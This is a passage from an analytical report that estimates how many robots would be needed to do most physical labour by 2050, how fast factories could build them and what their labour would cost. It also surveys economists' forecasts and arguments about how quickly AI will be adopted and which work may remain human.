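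The figure of 1.6 billion is a guess, and probably too low. It is 40% of the world's workforce, which Morgan Stanley analyst Adam Jonas puts at about 4 billion, as Maliarenko reports. McKinsey's figure for the United States is 35% of working hours, and the share must be a good deal higher in poorer countries.

Five thousand hours a year is nearly 14 hours a day. Agility Robotics wants its Digit v5 robot to work more than 20 hours a day, but that is still a target, according to Laurente-Ticong's *JPMorgan Forecasts 1.5 Million US Humanoid Robots by 2035*. Some jobs can't fill 5,000 hours a year however good the battery is, because restaurants close and harvests end. The eight-year life may also be too long. Seba, Dorr and Libby's *This time, we are the horses*, a very optimistic forecast by the firm RethinkX, uses a working life of 20,000 hours in its main example, which is only four years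 at 5,000 hours a year.

| Assumption changed | Robots needed | New robots a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 512 million | 64 million |
| 2.4 billion physical workers | 768 million | 96 million |
| 7,000 hours of work a year | 366 million | 46 million |
| Each robot lasts four years | 512 million | 128 million |
| Robots work at half of human speed | 1,024 million | 128 million |

Some forecasters expect factories to make roughly 1 million robots in 2030. If production then grew by 23% a year, it would reach 64 million a year in 2050. But only about 275 million robots would be in use that year, because factories would have made far fewer in earlier years. To have 512 million at work in 2050, production would have to grow by about 28% a year and reach nearly 130 million a year. If the world needed twice as many robots, the required growth would rise only to about 32%, so errors in the assumptions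 matter less than they appear to in the table.

Other industries have grown like this. MacAskill and Moorhouse note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that total solar capacity has increased more than 100,000-fold since 1976, which works out at about 27% a year. Carmakers build roughly 100 million vehicles a year, but they took more than a century to reach that rate. Seba and colleagues think robot production could eventually match that of smartphones, which they put at several billion a year. Actual smartphone sales are closer to 1.2 billion, and robots, unlike phones, have joints that wear out.

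### What factories could make by 2030

The most detailed study of robot production is Denain and Rivière's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Epoch AI, 2026). They ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual tasks and demand became almost unlimited. They assume that people still run the factories.

Humanoid production has recently doubled every six months. If that continued, factories would make about 75 million in 2031, more than the 64 million needed each year. Denain and Rivière don't trust this trend, because it starts from a tiny number and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Later sales figures support their doubts. In the first half of 2026, entertainment accounted for 33.6% of humanoid shipments, research and data collection for 27%, and factories and warehouses for only 17.7%, according to Xataka's *Imaginábamos a los robots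 humanoides trabajando en fábricas*.

To estimate how much a surge in demand could speed up production, Denain and Rivière looked at wars. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it, so the yearly multiplier became 2.2 times as large. For Soviet tanks it became about 1.4 times as large. Production of four-legged robots now doubles every ten months, which means it grows 2.3-fold a year. If a surge in demand made that multiplier 1.4 to 2.2 times as large, production would double roughly every five to seven months. Robot production might grow more slowly than this because wartime governments could order car factories to make tanks. On the other hand, a machine that can replace most manual workers would attract far more private money than any product in the comparison.

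Building the factories would also take time. Tesla's plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if money is not a constraint. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, though a company can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. Once a plant is open, output can rise quickly. Figure AI's *Ramping Figure 03 Production* reports that the company went from making one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days.

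Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 to 120,000 workers in total. At the same ratio, making 64 million would take about 130 plants and at most 770,000 workers. That workforce, which excludes suppliers, is very small compared with the more than a billion people whose work the robots would do.

Parts are a tighter limit than buildings. The world already makes far more cameras, batteries and bearings than robots could use, but too few precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong movement. A humanoid in the study's parts list needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year. Even if robot makers bought them all, they could build only 500,000 humanoids a year. Reaching 64 million would take 128 times as many reducers, or seven doublings. Physical work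 in kitchens and hospitals probably requires robots with very dexterous hands, which might need three times as many reducers each. But reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, and Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged.

The table gives their estimates of yearly production at the end of 2030 if the surge in demand comes at the end of 2027.

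| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Clearly achievable | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months | Not estimated | Not estimated |

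Historical growth rates alone would allow 10 to 30 million humanoids a year. The estimates in the table are lower because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories. For mature types such as robot arms, Denain and Rivière expect a surge in demand to cut the doubling time to between 10 and 16 months, which would raise production to roughly 3 to 8 million arms a year. Arms may matter more than humanoids for orderly work, since much of it doesn't require legs.

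Even the higher estimate for humanoids is far below a fleet of 510 million. If factories made 5 million in 2030, doubled output every year until it reached 64 million a year, and then held it there, the fleet would be complete in about 2040, some 12 years after the breakthrough. If output kept growing to 128 million a year, the fleet would be complete in about 2037.

However, a breakthrough at the end of 2027 is unlikely. If machines pass the mental threshold in about 2033 and the physical lag is ten to fifteen years, robots will become skilled enough in the mid-2040s. The industry will be larger by then, because less capable robots will already be selling. But an industry making 20 million robots a year in 2045 would need roughly five to nine more years to complete the fleet, so it might well not finish by 2050.

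### What would an hour of robot labour cost?

The price of a robot says little until one knows how much work it does. A simple formula for the cost of an hour of work at human speed is

cost per hour = (price ÷ lifetime hours + upkeep + supervision) ÷ speed,

where upkeep and supervision are costs per hour, and speed is 1 for a robot as fast as a person. In RethinkX's main example, a robot has a total lifetime cost of $200,000 and works for 20,000 hours, so its labour costs $10 an hour. Seba and colleagues expect robots to start below that, fall under $1 before 2035, and fall under 10 cents before 2045.

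Their starting point looks reasonable, at least for the hardware. The average humanoid sold for $29,600 in the first half of 2026, down from $37,000 a year earlier, according to research firm IDC, cited in Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı*. Spread over 20,000 hours of use, the 2026 price is about $1.50 an hour. Bank of America estimates that the parts for a Chinese humanoid cost $35,000 in 2025 and will cost less than $17,000 by 2030, according to Lichtenberg's *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (2026). The average sale price is below the 2025 parts cost probably because many of the robots sold are small, such as Unitree's $13,500 G1, which is the size of a child.

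Western machines are much more expensive. Bank of America puts the production cost of pilot models at $90,000 to $100,000, and The Robot Report cites a leading developer whose robots cost several hundred thousand dollars each. A firm that runs such a machine around the clock to recover its cost could often buy specialised equipment that does more for the same money.

The projected fall to 10 cents an hour is much harder to believe. Over 20,000 hours, that leaves $2,000 to buy, repair and power the robot. Electricity alone would take half of that if the robot drew 500 watts and power cost 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. A longer working life would help. Eight years at RethinkX's 7,000 hours a year would allow $5,600.

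One can also extrapolate from how prices have fallen as production has grown. Solar panels have become about 20% cheaper with each doubling of total capacity. Humanoids became 20% cheaper in the year to mid-2026, but the total number ever built roughly quadrupled, so the price fell only about 10% per doubling. At that rate, today's average robot would cost about $7,500, or nearly 40 cents an hour, by the time factories had built 500 million. This figure is rough because the average price depends on the mix of small and large robots. Morgan Stanley expects much slower falls, to $50,000 in rich countries by 2050 and as little as $15,000 in poorer ones, according to EMSNow's *Humanoids*.

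Supervision can cost more than the robot. Take a $30,000 robot that lasts 20,000 hours, needs repairs worth a tenth of its price each year, and works 5,000 hours a year at 70% of human speed. Suppose also that one helper on $30 an hour looks after ten robots. Ignoring electricity, the cost is

($1.50 + $0.60 + $3.00) ÷ 0.7 ≈ $7.30 an hour.

That would be attractive in an American warehouse but not in places where people do the same work for $2 an hour. Even if the robot and its repairs were free, the work would cost about $4.30 an hour. For the cost to get close to 10 cents an hour, one helper would have to look after hundreds of robots, so lowering the price of robot labour depends at least as much on better software as on cheaper parts.

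### Forecasts by banks

Several banks have published forecasts for humanoids. They have a commercial interest in the subject because they earn money when clients trade shares in robot companies and when those companies raise capital. Shah's *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 by 2030 as deployment ramps* reports a JPMorgan forecast that comes with a list of parts suppliers whose shares the bank favours. Barclays' forecast appears in an essay for the FII Institute that addresses investors directly.

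Banks' forecasts for 2026 have been wrong in both directions. Morgan Stanley began the year expecting companies to ship 14,000 humanoids in China, then raised its forecast to 28,000 and later to 50,000, according to The Next Web (2026). Bank of America's worldwide forecast of 90,000 looks too high. Companies shipped just over 38,000 in the first nine months, so to reach 90,000 they would have to ship more than three times as many in the fourth quarter as in the third.

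Even counts of humanoid robots already shipped are uncertain. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports figures for the first half of 2026 that range from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. Some of the difference may come from how "humanoid" is defined, since one popular model has two arms but moves on wheels.

The table also includes a 2024 forecast by Goldman Sachs, which comes from Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026).

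| Forecaster | What it covers | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| IDC | World shipments in 2030 | 750,000 |
| Bank of America | World shipments in 2030 | 1.2 million |
| Morgan Stanley | Chinese shipments in 2030 | 446,000 |
| JPMorgan | US production in 2030 | 300,000–400,000 |
| JPMorgan | US production in 2035 | About 1.5 million |
| Goldman Sachs | World shipments in 2035 | 1.4 million |
| Barclays | World market in 2035 | $40 billion, or up to $200 billion |
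| RethinkX | Robots in use within two decades | More than 1 billion |
| Morgan Stanley | Robots in use in 2050 | More than 1 billion |
| Bank of America | Robots in use in 2060 | 3 billion |

JPMorgan now expects the United States alone to make more humanoids in 2035 than Goldman Sachs, less than three years earlier, expected for the whole world. Barclays' central figure of $40 billion would buy about 1.3 million robots at $30,000 each, which is similar to Goldman's forecast.

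Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2050 is about twice the fleet of 510 million, but it doesn't imply that robots would do 80% of physical labour. Its *Humanoids* assigns about 930 million of the machines to "repetitive, simple, and structured work". If each did the work of 2.5 people, they would replace 2.3 billion workers. That is more than all the physical workers in the example, even though these robots wouldn't do less structured work such as wiring houses or lifting patients. The bank must therefore expect its robots to work fewer hours or more slowly than the example assumes, or to do much work that nobody does now. It also expects slow adoption until the mid-2030s and has warned investors about overcapacity, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026).

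Bank of America expects there to be 3 billion robots in 2060, ten years after the period this report covers, with 62% of them in people's homes. Most of the home robots would do unpaid housework, and the remaining 1.1 billion or so outside homes would be available for other uses.

### Robots that build robots

Production could grow much faster once robots do the building. The supply of workers now limits how fast industry can expand, because a company gains little from a factory it can't staff. If robots can staff factories, mines and power plants, industry can make its own workers and use them to make more, so growth compounds.

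MacAskill and Moorhouse, who work at the research organisation Forethought, give the example of a set of automated factories that can build an equal number of new ones in two years. If the owners devote 75% of the factories to building more, the number of factories grows 1.75-fold every two years, doubling about every two and a half years.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculates how fast a fully automated economy could reproduce everything it uses, assuming the production methods of 2017. He uses the US government's tables of what some 400 industries buy from one another. Physical output would double about once a year, or every 20 months if people consumed half of it.

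The early years would be slower, because today's economy makes a lot of consumer goods and services but few machine tools. In *The AI industrial explosion part 2 transition dynamics*, Binder models the change industry by industry. With machines running day and night, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year after full automation and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. If people ran the factories, this growth would take 10 to 12 years. The model leaves out some early delays and has a planner decide all investment, so real companies would probably be slower.

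Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI, expects even faster growth. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he argues that a machine economy might copy itself every few months, since some organisms reproduce in days. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that larger and more complex organisms reproduce more slowly. Shulman replied that this is largely because they have to find food and learn. Farmed chickens with unlimited food are far bigger at six weeks than wild adults, and a robot can copy another robot's skills instead of spending years learning them. The biological comparison makes rapid copying conceivable, but Binder's tables are better evidence of how long it takes to make steel, motors and power stations.

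This kind of growth could begin before robots pass the 80% threshold. Binder points out that it needs robots that can build, machine and assemble things, whether or not they can babysit. But fewer than a million people could assemble 64 million robots a year, so a shortage of workers would not be the main obstacle to that output. Robots that build robots would help more by putting up factories faster and expanding the supply of parts. They would make the biggest difference to growth far beyond 510 million.

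Energy would limit an economy that doubles every year more than it would limit the robot fleet itself. If 510 million robots each drew 500 watts for 5,000 hours a year, they would use an average of about 150 gigawatts, between 1% and 2% of the world's energy consumption. Doubling the economy every year would be harder to power because power stations take a lot of capital to build. In Binder's model, energy production takes about four years to double for the first time. If the economy ran on solar, batteries and nuclear power instead of fossil fuels, it would double about every two years rather than every year. Shulman's ultimate limit is waste heat, which would make the Earth too hot if energy use grew by a factor of thousands.

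Minerals are a smaller problem in the long run. Mining makes up only about 1% of output in Binder's tables, so even a large rise in mining costs would do little to slow growth. But in the short run, a shortage of one material can stop a production line. Robot motors need magnets made from rare earths, which come from only a few regions. According to Patsnap, a company that sells patent data, Elon Musk said in 2025 that Chinese export controls on these magnets had limited production of Tesla's humanoid robot.

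A power station or advanced factory normally takes one to three years to build, and permits could add years to that. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that if even one country waived its permit rules, it would soon have most of the world's industry, and Binder and Shulman argue something similar. This is a good reason to doubt that permits could stop an industrial explosion everywhere. But the country that waived its rules would still need magnets, chips and machine tools, which other governments could refuse to sell it.

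## Would machines that can do the work be given it?

Even if machines could do most work cheaply, and factories had built enough of them, employers, customers and governments would still decide how much work to give the machines. Most economists expect this shift to happen slowly. Even when asked to imagine machines that surpass people at most tasks by 2030, they expect more than half of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050.

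### What economists expect

That forecast comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey led by Ezra Karger and Otto Kuusela. It ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took people eight hours on average. The five groups were 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

The survey described three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all programming jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people. In the rapid scenario, machines surpass people at most mental and physical tasks, and a robot can help in any home or factory. An ability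 counted only if the machine was as cheap and reliable as a person. The rapid scenario therefore comes close to assuming that machines pass both 80% thresholds by 2030, so the main unknown is whether people would adopt them.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance of matching reality most closely, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 13% chance, and the public gave it 18%. The table shows the median forecasts for 2050, with company employees and policy researchers combined as "AI experts". Participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62% in early 2026.

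| Group | Yearly growth, overall forecast | Yearly growth, rapid scenario | Participation, overall forecast | Participation, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Economists expect participation to fall to 59.2% even in the slow scenario, largely because the population is ageing. In the rapid scenario they expect it to fall by 7 percentage points, so AI accounts for about 4 of those points, or some 10 million people. They also expect 6% unemployment in that scenario, so about 52% of adults would have a job, about an eighth below today's 59% or 60%.

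Since people who lose one kind of work often find another, productivity is a better guide to adoption than employment. To produce the output of 2025 with a fifth of the labour, output per hour would have to be five times as high. Reaching that by 2050 requires yearly growth of

5^(1/25) − 1 ≈ 6.6%.

In the rapid scenario, economists expect productivity to grow by 3.2% a year around 2030 and 4% around 2050. At those rates, output per hour in 2050 would be about 2.4 times its 2025 level, so producing 2025's output would take about 41% as much labour. This calculation is crude because it attributes all productivity growth to machines, including growth that would happen without AI. Still, it suggests that economists expect adoption to fall well short of 80% by 2050, even if machines could do the work by 2030.

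### Do experts disagree about AI or about the economy?

Economists disagree more about the effects of capable AI than about whether it will arrive soon. Suppose two economists give the rapid scenario a 10% and a 20% chance, but both expect labour force participation of 55% if it happens and 59% if it doesn't. Their overall forecasts differ by only 0.4 percentage points. Now suppose both give the scenario a 15% chance and still expect 59% if it doesn't happen, but one expects 45% if it does and the other expects 60%. Their overall forecasts then differ by more than two points.

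The Forecasting Research Institute measured both kinds of disagreement by splitting up the variance, or spread, of the economists' forecasts. For participation in 2050, disagreement about outcomes within the same scenario made up 40% of the variance, and disagreement about which scenario would happen made up 0.2%. Nearly all the rest was uncertainty within each economist's forecast. For growth in 2050, the figures were 19% and 0.3%.

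The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite, that people disagree about the economy because they disagree about AI. The survey doesn't fully refute him, because its scenarios stop in 2030. Two economists who both assume rapid progress until then may still imagine very different machines in 2045, and the calculation counts this as a disagreement about economics. The survey also combined robots and software in the same scenarios. The institute thinks this did little harm, because most people who departed from the scenarios made the same change, assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics.

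There is also a lot of uncertainty around the median forecasts. Pooling the economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario gives roughly a one-in-seven chance that labour force participation falls below 45% by 2050, which would mean tens of millions of people had left the workforce.

### Comparative advantage

People can keep working alongside machines that are better at everything, because even the best machine can do only one thing at a time. Suppose an AI can draft 100 contracts or settle 10 complaints in an hour, while a person can draft one contract or settle one complaint. The AI gives up drafting 10 contracts for each complaint it settles, while the person gives up drafting only one. Because the person gives up less, they have a comparative advantage in settling complaints.

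If the person settles complaints, the AI can draft 10 more contracts for every hour the person works. At $5 a contract, an employer would gain by paying up to $50 for that hour. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* quotes, then disputes, the argument that everyone has a comparative advantage in something by definition. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* applies the argument to radiologists. While a radiologist talks to one patient, the AI can use the computing power it would have needed for that conversation to diagnose thousands of other scans.

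The $50 depends on the AI's time being scarce. At $5 a contract, an hour of it is worth $500. Suppose companies now build so many data centres that an hour costs $20. Competition then pushes the price of a contract down to 20 cents, and the 10 extra contracts are worth $2. The person still has a comparative advantage in settling complaints, but the wage can't exceed what the AI would cost:

highest wage = price of an hour of AI × AI hours needed = $20 × 0.1 = $2.

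For physical work, the cost of a robot sets the same kind of limit. It would be about $7.30 an hour for the supervised robot priced earlier.

Comparative advantage therefore stops protecting wages once machines are cheap and plentiful, and it may stop protecting jobs too. If training, office space and mistakes cost an employer more than $2 an hour, the person in the example isn't worth hiring even for free. A minimum wage would have the same effect. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car. The theory doesn't guarantee a job for everyone who wants one, or a wage they can live on.

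### Bottlenecks before and after capable robots

Wages could hold up much better while robots still do physical work badly. Körding and Marinescu argue that AI would then run into "intelligence saturation", where each addition of intelligence raises output by less because physical capacity hasn't kept up. *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy* compares this to batting in baseball, where a smarter player can better predict where the ball will go but still can't hit one that is out of reach.

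Their model combines physical output, P, with the output of mental work, I. A simplified version that weights the two equally is

Y = [0.5 × P^ρ + 0.5 × I^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where Y is total output and ρ measures how easily one kind of output can replace the other. Suppose P stays at 1 and ρ is −1, so that each is a poor replacement for the other. Raising I from 1 to 10 increases total output from 1 to 1.82. Raising it to 100 increases output only to 1.98, and no amount of AI can bring it above 2. But if ρ is 0.5, so that video calls and software can replace a lot of physical goods and visits, raising I to 100 increases total output to about 30. Kording and Marinescu assume poor replacement, based on how hard it is to substitute machines for workers in manufacturing.

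As AI takes over mental work in this model, it pushes wages up by making physical work more valuable, as when better planning lets a builder finish more houses. It also pushes them down by moving former office workers into physical jobs, where they compete for a limited supply of tools and buildings. In the main simulation, wages rise at first and then fall. If the stock of AI doubles every six months, however, wages keep rising until AI has taken over all mental work, and then level off. Automation can lower wages in the model only if the share of workers in mental jobs falls, so a drop in that share would be an early warning that wages may fall.

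A reader of their article objected that AI could also design robots and the factories that make them, so physical capacity would grow quickly too. That is a good reason to doubt that saturation would be permanent, but it could still last for most of the period to 2050. If machines pass the physical threshold 10 to 15 years after the mental one, and factories need another five to nine years to build enough robots, physical work would limit output for 15 to 24 years after the mental threshold.

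*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) describes what might happen once computers can do all work, including physical work through the machines they control. It calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with producing energy or food. It calls other work, such as crafts or live performance, supplementary because the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it.

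In this model, machines eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work. It might seem more efficient for people to specialise in some bottlenecks and machines in the rest. But the number of people is roughly fixed while computing power keeps growing, so the human bottlenecks would hold everything else back. When all work is a bottleneck, output eventually becomes

Y = A × (Q + H).

Here Q is the computing power available, H is the computing power needed to replace all human workers, and A is the output from one unit of computing power. Labour's share of income is H ÷ (Q + H). If H is 100 units, that share is 50% when Q is also 100, and about 1% when Q is 10,000. Everyone could still have a job at that point, but output would fall by only about 1% if they all stopped working.

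Restrepo argues that average wages would nevertheless be at least as high as before AI. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so they must be earning at least that much outside it. The argument fails if the zone needs land or energy that the AI economy can outbid it for. It also applies only to the average, so many individuals could still lose a great deal.

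Labour's share of income stops falling if machines can never do some essential physical work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* gives an example in which it settles at half. Kording and Marinescu's model is probably the better guide to the years when robots are still scarce, and Restrepo's to the years after. In both models, people can keep working while machines produce most of the economy's output.

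### Will AI spread slowly or quickly?

The best-known case for slow adoption is "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean that AI will spread as electricity did, and they expect its effects to be as large as those of the industrial revolution. Narayanan restated the argument in a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*

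Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the process by which AI changes work into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, some people start using the products, and organisations then reorganise around them. Narayanan thinks the last stage takes decades and has barely begun, even in software engineering. He argues that electricity took about 40 years to transform factories because replacing steam engines with electric generators achieved little until owners also changed layouts, jobs and training.

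Narayanan's team also measured how reliable AI agents are, for example whether they succeed at the same task every time. Over about two years, the agents' accuracy rose sharply, but their reliability rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points. An agent that always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks can take those tasks over, but if it fails at random 30% of the time, somebody has to check everything it does.

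In software engineering, writing and fixing code was perhaps a third of the job, and the rest was deciding what to build, testing it, delivering it and taking responsibility for it. If AI did the coding instantly and nothing else changed, the same project would still take about two-thirds as long. Narayanan also points to translation, where AI was close to human quality almost a decade ago. Cheaper translation led people to translate more, and the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable.

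Narayanan also said that language models seemed nowhere near matching the great leaps of human scientific creativity. AI's results in mathematics have since weakened that claim, but his argument about adoption doesn't depend on it, because he thinks today's models could already transform the economy if organisations knew how to use them.

AI could be adopted faster than electricity was, because it removes some of the obstacles that slowed electricity down. Factories had to buy motors and often put up new buildings, whereas office workers can use a chatbot on the computers they already have. AI can also do some of the reorganising that adoption requires. Old software is a common reason firms can't adopt new tools, and in 2026 AI agents rewrote very large programs in days or months. If AI becomes good at management, it could redesign a company's procedures as well. New firms could avoid having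 to reorganise by building around AI from the start, and could then take customers from older firms.

Companies can hand work to machines quickly when a task is easy to separate from the rest of a job. Wong (2026), in *The Skill Content of AI*, reports that a chatbot IKEA introduced in 2021 was resolving about 47% of customer inquiries within two years. IKEA retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as interior design consultants rather than laying them off.

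Narayanan's case is stronger for physical work, which needs machines, safety tests and often new buildings. For mental work, a gap of 10 to 20 years between AI being able to do most of it and being given most of it seems more plausible than 40, with large differences between industries.

### What the figures show so far

By late 2026, AI use at work was widespread but mostly light. About a quarter of American businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December, and the share was above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it every day. In a McKinsey survey published that August, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, and that share had stopped rising.

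The number of users fits the case for fast adoption, since ChatGPT was only four years old. The low daily use and unchanged profits fit Narayanan's case better. But agents that can often finish a day's work are very new, so employers have had little time to adopt them. These figures also count people who use AI, and someone who uses it every day may still do nearly all of their work themselves.

Economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey forecast the share of American working hours that generative AI will assist with, which is closer to a measure of the amount of work involved. The share was an estimated 3.35% in 2024. They expected it to reach 10% in 2030 and 40% in 2050, or 62% in 2050 in the rapid scenario. Superforecasters expected 33% in that scenario. Assisting with work falls far short of taking it over, so all of these forecasts imply that people will still do more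 than 20% of mental labour in 2050.

Studies of employment give a mixed picture. In a 2025 study included in the institute's review, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Employment of older workers changed little, and wages in those occupations rose. This is consistent with firms no longer hiring beginners for work that AI can do, but keeping experienced people to check the AI's work.

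Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark. But they found no strong link between a firm adopting AI and cutting back on young workers. If AI had caused the decline, firms that adopted it should have cut back more than firms that didn't. Higher interest rates or a slump in technology hiring might explain part of the decline in both countries. Other researchers found that the overall mix of American occupations had hardly changed.

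AI may be affecting pay before it affects employment. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) describes an analysis by the economist Torsten Slok, who used records of how people use Claude. Wages had grown more slowly in the occupations that used it most, while employment there was unchanged. American unemployment was only 4.1% in July 2026, although Holy Cross Magazine's *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?* adds that the workforce was shrinking and that employers often cited AI as a reason for layoffs. Narayanan doubts that explanation because every company he and Kapoor examined that blamed layoffs on AI was under financial pressure and had a reason to do so.

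None of this amounts to machines taking over most mental labour. But we would expect roughly the same in the first years of a fast transition, so this evidence can't show which side is right.

### Work that may stay human

Some work may remain with people even if machines do it better. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a survey in which Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. The public supported automating 30% of the occupations with the AI available at the time. When told to imagine AI that was better and cheaper than people, they supported automating 58%. They rejected automating a small group of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, however good the AI was.

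If people acted on these answers and the other 42% of occupations were of average size, those occupations would be more than enough to keep adoption below 80%. People probably won't always act on them. Anyone can tell a researcher that therapists should be human, but a patient who insists on one may have to pay $150 an hour. Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. Surely most wouldn't, though many might still want a nurse in the room.

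Trust also seems to matter a lot. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people rated how much of various everyday tasks they wanted to automate, from 0 for none to 4 for everything. Even travel, the highest-rated area, averaged only 2.4. Each extra point of trust in the AI went with a rating about half a point higher. If trust causes that difference, reluctance should fade as people get used to reliable systems.

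Wong argues that some work will stay human however cheap computing becomes, because AI learns from records, and records don't contain the experience of being present. Good teachers, for example, learn to notice when a pupil has given up, and they learn it by being in the room. The argument helps explain why office clerks and nurses may fare differently even though common measures rate both as highly exposed to AI. But an AI could learn from thousands of recorded lessons which responses kept pupils trying, without feeling what a teacher feels, and robots that work with people will collect far more such recordings. The limit Wong describes therefore looks more likely to delay the automation of this work for a long time than to prevent it.

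Law and liability protect jobs more reliably than preferences do, but they may protect few hours of work. A country can require a judge to pass sentence, a doctor to approve a prescription or an engineer to sign the plans for a bridge. If AI has done all the preparation, the signature may take ten minutes. Legislators could require more human involvement, and workers who fear for their jobs will press them to. Firms may also keep people on because somebody has to be responsible when a machine causes harm.

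A rough estimate of how much work people will reserve for themselves can start from 100 hours of paid labour in a rich country today. The hours and shares in the table are judgements.

| Kind of work | Hours | Share reserved for people |
|---|---|---|
| Caring for children, the old and the ill; teaching; therapy; religious work | 18 | 30–70% |
| Management, government, law and policing | 12 | 10–30% |
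| Hospitality, entertainment, sport and personal services | 10 | 10–40% |
| Everything else | 60 | 0–5% |

The total is between 8 and 23 hours, with about 15 as a reasonable middle value. Reserved work could exceed 20% of labour, but only if nearly every share is close to the top of its range. Reserving work for humans would limit adoption, not what machines can do, unless one thinks that being human is part of doing the job well, as it arguably is for a priest.

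These are shares of today's working hours. As machines make other things cheaper, people are likely to spend more on services that only people provide. In the rapid scenario, economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expect care and service jobs to grow from 46% of the American labour force to 57% by 2050. People could then be doing much more than a fifth of the work in 2050, even if machines had taken over more than 80% of the work done in 2025.
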